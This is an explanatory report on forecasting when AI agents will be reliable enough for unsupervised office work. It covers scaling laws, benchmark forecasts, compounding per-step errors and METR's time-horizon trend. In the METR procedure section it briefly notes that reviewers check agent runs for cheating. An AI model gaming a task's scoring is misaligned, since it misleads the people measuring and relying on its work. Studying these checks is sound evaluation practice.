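# Can scaling laws and compute trends predict when AI agents will be reliable enough for broad autonomous use?

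## What is being predicted, and the steps from compute to deployment

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little or no human input between steps. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text; ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Companies already give agents pieces of software work, customer service and research. Researchers, investors and governments want to know when people will be able to give agents whole tasks in most office occupations without checking the results. The computing power that goes into the largest models has grown for more than a decade, and test scores and the length of the tasks that agents complete have risen with it. Most forecasters start from one of these trends and extend it until it reaches a level that looks sufficient.

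Forecasts often disagree because they concern different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three such events in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's staff directed the work and checked the facts.) First, a system with some capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Second, businesses build the capability into widely used products and routines. Third, productivity, employment or security measurably change. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Autonomous use of agents belongs to the second stage. It is a matter of what people do with a system, so a test result alone cannot show that it has happened.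 The gaps between stages vary a great deal. American factories took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity after they began to adopt it, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

### How an agent works

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from two developers. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, which develops Claude, defines them by whether the model itself directs the process and the use of tools. The choice of definition affects which systems count as agents. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a program is a workflow if its developer has fixed the order of the steps in advance, even if a language model carries out every step. In an agent, the model chooses the next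 step. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison gives a shorter definition with much the same meaning, describing an agent as a language model that uses tools in a bounded loop to achieve a goal.

A person states a goal, and software usually called the scaffold passes it to the model with a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a customer database. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result as text for the model to read before it chooses again. This loop continues until the model reports that the task is finished, stops to ask the person something, or reaches the developer's limit on the number of rounds. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test in which agents train other language models, describes the model as planning and picking the tools, and the scaffold as providing access to them and managing the loop.

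An agent's success depends on more than its model. Anthropic's engineers found that one of their coding agents kept making mistakes with file locations after moving to a different folder. They changed the agent's tool to accept only complete file paths, and the mistakes stopped. This improvement did not come from more computing power, so trends in computing power would not have predicted it.

Forecasts use the word "compute" for training compute, the part of it spent on post-training, and reasoning compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Post-training is all the training that follows the first long pass over text. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model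 attempts tasks whose results a program can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a good score. Reasoning compute is what the model uses while answering, to work through longer chains of intermediate steps, make several attempts, or check its work. The report finds that improvements have increasingly come from post-training and reasoning compute rather than from larger models alone, which is a problem for any forecast that counts only the size of the training run.

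Researchers use benchmarks to measure what models have gained from the compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In τ-bench, for instance, an agent talks to simulated airline customers and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past models, that predicts a model's error or score from its size, data or compute.

### What would count as broad autonomous use

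Broad autonomous use means that people in many occupations routinely delegate whole tasks to AI agents without anyone checking each result. This excludes software that only completes a sentence or a line of code, demonstrations and pilot projects, and success confined to programming. A survey of twenty large office occupations could test whether broad use has arrived. It would ask whether most employers in each occupation give agents at least one common kind of task and let most of the results take effect without anyone checking them. The number of occupations and the two "most" thresholds are arbitrary, but a forecast can't be tested without some such numbers.

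By that standard, broad autonomous use had not arrived at the start of 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the company's customers. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. The sample covers only one company's customers, Claude itself classified the calls, and some customers may review results later without Anthropic seeing it, so the true share of unchecked work could be higher or lower than this suggests. These limitations are less likely to explain the concentration in software.

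How often an agent must succeed depends on who checks its work. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 supplier invoices a day. The agent reads each one, matches it to an order, enters the amount and schedules the payment, and it gets 9 in 10 right.

If a clerk reviews every result, the agent is already worth using. Suppose an invoice takes five minutes to process by hand and one minute to check. Processing 1,000 invoices a day by hand takes about 83 hours of work. Checking the agent's results takes about 17 hours and redoing the 100 wrong ones takes about 8, so the company saves about 58 hours a day. A wrong payment goes out only if the clerk misses the error.

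If the clerk reviews a random sample of 50 invoices a day, she finds about 5 of the 100 errors and the other 95 go through. The sample lets her estimate the error rate and notice if it jumps, but this warning gets weaker as the agent improves. At one wrong invoice a day, a daily sample of 50 turns up an error once every twenty days on average.

If nobody reviews anything, the company makes 100 wrong entries a day and learns of them from its suppliers.

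*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between augmentation, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, and automation, where the output is the final action. According to the paper, a 90% success rate can be good enough for an assistant but unacceptable for autonomous use if nobody can predict which tasks the agent will get wrong. The paper also credits human review with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. Wide adoption of agents is therefore weak evidence that they are ready to work alone, because people can use agents widely with review at success rates that would be far too low without it.

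A more capable agent does not automatically become more autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and ranks five levels by how much is left for the user to do, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A developer can build the same model into a product at any of these levels. Users also move between levels as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They have moved from approving each action to watching the agent, so they still supervise it.

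### From a trend to a date

An argument that starts from computing trends and ends with a date for broad autonomous use needs six premises:

1. Compute and the other inputs to AI keep growing at a known rate.
2. Those inputs predict scores on agent tasks.
3. The scores track the length of task that an agent can complete.
4. Success at the 50% level tells forecasters about success at the 99% level.
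5. Results on tests carry over to real work.
6. Forecasters know what success rate deployment requires.

Few forecasts state all six. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, gives a typical and careful extrapolation. It uses the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) at which an agent reaches a given success rate. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon at 50% and at 80% success, but not at 99%, and extends the lines to estimate when the horizon will reach a working day, a 40-hour week, a month and a year. The paper warns that the horizon "is not the time an agent can work unattended" and that the dates hold only if the trend continues.

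The early premises have some evidence behind them, but it has gaps. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. They give two figures for the increase this could produce by 2030, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold, which correspond to three and five years of growth at that rate. The choice of starting year alone therefore changes the answer by a factor of 25. Extrapolations of time horizon also depend on compute growth, even when they don't mention it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives from a simple model that the horizon must grow in proportion to compute. Under OpenAI's own compute projection, the model predicts that agents able to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time will arrive seven years later than a straight-line extrapolation suggests. The paper describes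 its experimental support for the model as limited.

Scores are harder to predict from inputs than the phrase "scaling law" implies. The classic laws predict loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next piece of text, and a given amount of loss means the same thing for a small model as for a large one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that this isn't true of scores on open-ended tasks. A ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale may not be the same achievement as a ten-point gain at the top, so a smooth curve through these scores is a weaker basis for prediction than one through loss.

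The connection between scores and task length looks better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability number for each model. It fits a straight line from that number to the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85, so the line accounts for 85% of the variation. In the fitted formula, one extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. This fit calls for caution because both quantities have risen over the same few years, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate.

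A forecaster who is 95% sure of five of the premises and 30% sure of the sixth should be at most 30% confident in the predicted date, however many data points support the other five. A false premise can also make the predicted date too late. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the claim, argues that current models could handle more autonomy than users give them. If it is right, users' habits and lack of trust are delaying some unsupervised use, which could come sooner than a capability trend implies.

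### The invoice agent, premise by premise

A clerk takes five minutes to process an invoice. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues report that agents completed 30-minute software tasks about 80% of the time. If task length were the only constraint, and if office work resembled software work, invoice processing would already be autonomous. For short tasks like this one, compute, scores and task length have already grown enough, but the premises from 4 onwards remain open.

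Premise 4 concerns going from frequent success to near-certain success, which matters because even a small chance of error per step can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose a task has *n* independent steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance of success is then *pⁿ*. With 99% per step and 100 steps, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

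| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The invoice agent fits the top left of the table. If an invoice takes ten steps, succeeding 9 times in 10 corresponds to about 99% success per step. If the same agent has to reconcile a supplier's whole account, which takes 100 steps, it fails more often than it succeeds. To get the longer job right 99% of the time, it must cut its errors per step by a factor of a hundred. Real errors may not be independent, because an agent can notice a mistake and repair it, or build on it and make things worse. The table is therefore a baseline for comparison, not a measurement of any agent.

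Premise 5 concerns the step from tests to real work. The company would have tested the agent on a few hundred past invoices with known answers, but the documents that arrive each day include sideways scans, duplicates, and a letter from a purported supplier announcing new bank details. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests often overstates usefulness in practice. They cite a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed significant human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. An agent that handles 90% of the test set correctly might handle 80% of the day's documents correctly, and the company would need a clerk to check them to find out.

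Last, someone has to decide what success rate is good enough. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their study, proposes 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work. The range is their own view and is not derived from data on agents. For the invoice company, it would mean between one wrong invoice a day and one every hundred days. A firm whose errors are mostly stationery bills that it can correct next month might accept a rate below 99.9%. If one error in fifty is a large transfer to a fraudster, even one wrong invoice a day means several such transfers a year, and the firm may want a person to check every change of bank details however well the agent scores.

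## Scaling laws: how far training compute predicts success on agent tasks

The claim that compute predicts scores on agent tasks gets much of its credibility from a better-tested result about predicting text. During pre-training, the first long stage of training on text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

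Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that this loss falls along a power law as training compute rises:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)⁰·⁰⁵

Here C is training compute, split optimally between model size and data, and C₀ is a constant the researchers fitted to their results. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, from any starting point on the curve. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. A developer can therefore train a series of models with little compute, fit the line, and estimate the loss of a model that needs much more compute before training it.

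Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The N term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the D term is the loss added by limited training data. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should increase both model size and data by a factor of about 3.2. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the size and 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same amount of compute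 as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

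L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/D⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

This formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The gap is a little over 1%, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which was more than 7 points above Gopher. Using 100 times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between model size and data, would lower the predicted loss to about 1.89. But the formula doesn't predict what share of invoices an agent with that loss would process correctly.

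Even predictions of loss become less accurate as they extrapolate to more compute. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the lower-compute runs in the original data and found that its predictions worsened as they extended them to runs with up to 50 times more compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, a factor of 50 is about two and a half years of growth. Li and Maddison's own formula extrapolates better, over as much as a thousandfold increase in compute, but they tested it on models of at most 2 billion parameters.

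### A task with fifty steps

Suppose a task has 50 independent steps and the agent must get every one right, as in the invoice example. Suppose also, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in training compute halves the chance of error at each step.

| Training compute | Steps right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 80% | about 0.001% |
| 10× | 90% | 0.5% |
| 100× | 95% | 8% |
| 1,000× | 97.5% | 28% |
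| 10,000× | 98.75% | 53% |
| 100,000× | 99.4% | 73% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the two smallest models would each usually score 0 or 1. A forecaster who had seen only those scores would have no reason to expect 28% two rows further down, even though the error rate fell steadily, halving from each row to the next.

A small mistake in the predicted error rate per step causes a much larger mistake in predicted task success, because the success rate per step is raised to the fiftieth power for a 50-step task. A forecaster who predicts 1.25% errors per step when the true rate is 2% is off by less than one percentage point, but predicts 53% success on whole tasks when the agent achieves 36%.

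Loss is also an average over all tokens, and most tokens in an agent's work don't matter much. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites measurements by Fang and colleagues in which a model's success on tasks correlated with its prediction error on about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text, and almost not at all with its error on the other 91%. An invoice agent may write several hundred routine words and fail because it gets one digit of an account number wrong, an error that barely raises its average loss.

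### Whether sudden jumps are real

Real models have shown sharp rises like the one in the table, and researchers disagree about the cause. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They say that extending the smaller models' scores could not have predicted such an ability. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, the score of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then rose well above chance.

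The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without that redesign, which showed that the obstacle had been scale rather than the method.

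In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most such jumps come from how researchers measure performance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a pass-or-fail metric can produce a sudden jump even if the chance of correct reasoning rises smoothly, and that the jump mostly disappears when researchers plot a continuous measure instead. The fifty-step table is an example. Schaeffer and his co-authors allowed that some jumps might be genuine.

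Wei and colleagues had already accepted part of this explanation. On six of their tasks, loss improved while scores were still near chance. But they called the explanation incomplete because scores also jump on multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to get a long answer exactly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives stronger evidence for this objection. It rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure, and performance still began to improve only once pre-training loss had fallen below a threshold.

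The dispute matters less for forecasting agents than its prominence suggests. A continuous metric can show progress, but someone delegating a task needs to know how often the agent finishes it. Forecasters must therefore convert the metric into a rate of whole-task success, and *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found this conversion too noisy to be useful on a word-unscrambling task, even assuming the metric could be predicted perfectly.

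A third explanation is that chance differences between training runs can produce apparent jumps in ability, which makes a single model's performance harder to predict. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times on the same addition problems, changing only the random seed (the number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its data). They then tested the models on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, separating models that had learned to handle longer sums from those that hadn't. The chance of landing in the successful cluster rose gradually with model size, so the average across seeds rose smoothly while the most common result jumped. The clusters remained under a continuous metric.

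They found something similar in a real language model by resetting the top layers of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times and retraining it each time on a data mixture that included MMLU questions. With one mixture, some copies scored near 0% and others at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of a model three times larger scored at least about 25%. It's unclear how much a leading model's scores still depend on this kind of luck, because the skill was mostly learning to answer in the required format and nobody can afford to repeat the experiment 80 times at the largest scale. Most scaling curves can't reveal it because they use only one training run per model size.

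### From compute to a capability score, and from the score to a benchmark

Direct predictions of performance on a single benchmark are erratic, so many forecasters first predict an intermediate quantity and then use it to predict the benchmark score. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 publicly available models instead of training new ones.

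1. Collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Models that do well on one tend to do well on others, so a weighted sum of the scores captures most of the differences between models. Statisticians call the best such sum the first principal component, and here it serves as a capability score, S.
2. For each family of models, fit a straight line from the logarithm of training compute to S. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.
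3. Fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, from S to the score on the benchmark of interest: score = 1 / (1 + e^−(aS + b)), where a and b are constants.
4. For a planned model, read S off the line and the benchmark score off the curve.

The sigmoid has the right general shape, since a score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. With a = 1, going from 50% to 90% takes 2.2 units of capability, going from 90% to 99% takes another 2.4, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes 2.3 more. If the curve held that far up, every further tenfold cut in failures would require about as much added capability as going from 50% to 90%. But the fit has very little data near 100%, so the shape of the curve there is largely an assumption.

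Ruan and colleagues report that the method precisely predicts GPT-4's agent performance from simpler benchmarks that don't involve agents. This is good evidence that agent skill is not separate from general capability. It is weaker evidence that agent skill can be predicted years ahead, because the method needs benchmark results from a new model family before it can place that family on the curve, as Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*.

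### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues set out to predict the best model available at a given time. They compared six methods on 38 models and six question-answering and instruction-following benchmarks, each time fitting the method to older models and testing it on newer ones. Half of the methods started from training compute and half from the model's release date. Some went straight to the benchmark score. Others passed through the first principal component or through Elo, a rating that comes from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

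| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better predictions than compute on both of the indirect routes. Pimpale and colleagues suggest this is because release date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. The ranking rests on few data points, since only a handful of models are the best of their time, and some test periods lasted just two months.

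The best-known forecast of agent scores in this literature used release date and Elo as inputs instead of training compute, partly because developers of most leading models no longer publish their compute. It covered three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real reported software bugs; Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges; and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks scored so that human experts get 1.

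| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Well-tuned agent, January 2026 | Best guess for a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are for well-tuned agents. The 33-point difference between the two SWE-bench forecasts comes from the work people do on an agent after its model is trained. With the same training compute, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks using the paper's simple scaffold and 62% using the best public one.

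The SWE-bench Verified forecast for well-tuned agents was somewhat high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the forecast for January 2026. That gap is smaller than the method's typical error in the backtests. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their data mostly predated models that use a lot of reasoning compute. Their much lower forecast of 54% was for agents with a basic scaffold and no extra reasoning compute, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figure. The Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts are harder to judge, since scores on both depend on how many attempts and how much time an evaluator allows.

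This was a single forecast, roughly correct eleven months ahead, on a benchmark where developers were working hard to raise their scores. It modestly supports extending a trend based on release dates, but offers hardly any support for a law relating compute to agent success.

### Tasks that don't follow the curve

Pooling many benchmarks can hide irregularities in individual ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study by Gadre and colleagues. It counted a task as predictable if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the pre-training loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell again, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

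Small experimental choices could also reverse a result. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one collection of text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another. The order flipped when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean line in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

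Some of the irregularity is probably less serious than it looks. BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, showed no trend in one study because the models were too similar in loss, but it did show one in a study with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also note that all their data come from two projects, and that better techniques may make these laws dependable, just as training neural networks was once notoriously difficult and is now routine. None of the 46 tasks involves an agent.

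Supporters of these laws have a better reply if they hold more variables constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which pre-training loss tracked capability across model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stayed the same. This helps developers compare designs on one dataset. It helps outside forecasters less, because companies change their data from one model to the next and rarely say how. The same review finds that choosing the metric carefully removes some but not all of the irregular behaviour.

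Averaging over many tasks helps more. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen, which found that compute predicted the combined score on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, but not the scores on individual tasks. We would expect this if scores on different tasks jump at different scales. The combined score would then rise steadily, and a forecaster could extend the trend without knowing which task will jump next. A company that wants to automate one kind of work doesn't get this benefit.

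### Predicting agents instead of answers

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the 2026 work closest to a scaling law for agents, though it predicts scores from benchmark results and running time rather than training compute. It covers ten model versions on 71 long research and engineering tasks, some with runs of up to 12 hours. The researchers reduced each model's results on 29 outside benchmarks to five capability numbers. For each category of task, they then fitted a curve that predicts the average score from those numbers and the running time. Curves fitted to the early part of the runs predicted scores in the later part with an average error of 2.3 points, and an average R² of 0.84 across the ten categories.

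That is less impressive given that simply assuming each score would stay the same gave an error of 3.1 points. The method also used models' earlier scores to predict their later scores on the same tasks, which is much easier than predicting the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet. Between the first and last intervals, average scores rose from 38 to 45, but the share of models still making progress on a typical task fell from 83% to 48%.

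*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measures the effect of scale more directly, though it uses model size as a proxy for compute. Mittal tested nine models on artificial tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell with the number of steps roughly as the fifty-step example assumes. Among the six open models, which ranged from about 1 billion to 671 billion parameters, larger models tended to be more accurate per step, but the correlation was only 0.36. On a task that required following a hidden chain by calling a tool, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps, compared with 13% for the 7-billion-parameter version. At sixteen steps, the larger model succeeded 13% of the time and the smaller one 33%. Each score appears to come from about 15 trials, so the reversal may be due to chance. The models are also old, and the study has a single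 author. At most, it shows that a larger model's clear advantage on a short task can disappear on a longer version of the same task.

### What an average leaves out

Scaling laws predict best when the target is an average over many tokens or tasks and the model is built much like those used to fit the law. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised also needs to know other things, including how much its results vary between runs. A predicted score of 80% could mean that the agent always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100, or that it solves each task in four out of five attempts. The employer could give the first agent those 80 tasks, but could not safely leave the second unsupervised on any task.

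Current forecasts are also too imprecise to predict rare failures. The best method in Pimpale and colleagues' backtests was typically off by 8 percentage points. The success rates of an invoice agent that fails once in 100 invoices and one that fails once in 1,000 differ by only 0.9 points. A forecast with errors of that size can't distinguish the two agents, even though the first makes ten times as many wrong payments.

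Converting a level of compute into a date also requires forecasting how fast compute will grow. If a scaling law implied that agents need ten times today's training compute to reach some score, reaching that level would take about 17 months at fivefold annual growth and about 25 months at threefold. Forecasting from release dates, as Pimpale and colleagues did, doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it assumes that compute and algorithms will keep improving at their recent pace. Even with that assumption, their interval for when an agent would match human experts on RE-Bench was nearly eight years wide.

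## The time horizon: the trend that most forecasts extend

Forecasts of autonomous agents tend to extend the time horizon rather than a benchmark score, because a trend in scores soon reaches the 100% maximum. Task length has no upper limit, and most people understand the difference between an hour's work and a month's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon for METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. The horizon is measured in human working time, and agents usually finish the same task several times faster.

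### From a set of tasks to a horizon

METR sets out its procedure alongside its results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR assembles the tasks. The suite it adopted in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest amount to looking up a fact, and the longest take a professional up to about 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
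2. METR times people on the tasks. It pays skilled contractors to work as fast as they can, generally from the same instructions the agents get, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes.
3. METR runs the agent six times on each task, with limits on time and text. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
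4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

The human completion times are the least reliable part of the time-horizon estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count about four human attempts on a typical task. METR has no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

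The curve in step 4 is:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The constant h is the 50% horizon, because (t/h)ᵝ equals 1 when t = h, which makes S one half. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2ᵝ. Setting S to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/β).

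Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's first task suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These horizons imply a β of about 0.58. With that value, the curve predicts 91% success on five-minute tasks, 71% on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks.

Older models had about the same 80% horizon as Opus 4.5, though their 50% horizons were shorter. This may be partly because the formula has only two constants, so better results on the longest tasks can flatten the whole curve and lower the 80% horizon. Thomas Kwa, first author of the original paper, warned in a January 2026 note for METR that the 80% figure is not a fully independent estimate. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks.

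Even among tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models in METR's data. Of the sets of repeated runs, 83% were all successes or all failures, compared with the 60% or so expected if the runs had been independent. Six runs of one task therefore give METR much less information than one run of each of six tasks would.

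### The series and its doubling times

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values are from the table METR (2026) published with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. GPT-5's value is more than 50% longer than on the first suite, although the model hadn't changed. METR acknowledges that replacing tasks slightly changes what it estimates.

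METR estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The slope depends heavily on the release date at which the line starts. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
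| 2019 to early 2025, first suite | about 7 months | 3.3× | 24 months |
| 2019 to 2025, Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6× | 22 months |
| From 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9× | 15 months |
| From 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17× | 10 months |

The rates differ mainly because growth was faster after 2023 than before, and a trend fitted from 2019 averages the slow years with the fast ones. Starting in 2024 captures the recent pace, but it leaves fewer models and a shorter period, so a few unusual releases can change the estimated rate.

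Most later estimates of the doubling time are about four months. That is the slope in Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and METR gets a similar 131 days when it starts the trend in 2023. As a rough check, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 35 months and 7.7 doublings apart, or about four and a half months per doubling.

A correction that METR made in March 2026 explains little of the gap between 89 days and four months. It fixed a mistake in the fitting procedure, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling. Two years at 89 days per doubling contain more than eight doublings, so losing a third of one lengthens the doubling time to only about 93 days.

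The acceleration in 2025 is less certain. Most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts. If METR has systematically misjudged how long these tasks take humans, it has also misjudged the acceleration, because only recent models complete enough of them for the error to matter. Kwa credits this point to his colleague Tom Cunningham.

### The case for extending the line

Few trends in AI have lasted as long as this one. It starts with models from 2019 that had horizons of a few seconds, and it covers tasks that differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Nguyen and Fithian criticise how METR estimates horizons but don't challenge the exponential trend. They point out that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate any model's horizon, so the method does not build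 in the steady growth.

Extending the trend would also have correctly predicted that horizons would keep growing with new models, but it would have underestimated how fast. According to Kwa's note, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, whereas the paper's seven-month doubling time implied growth of 2.4 times.

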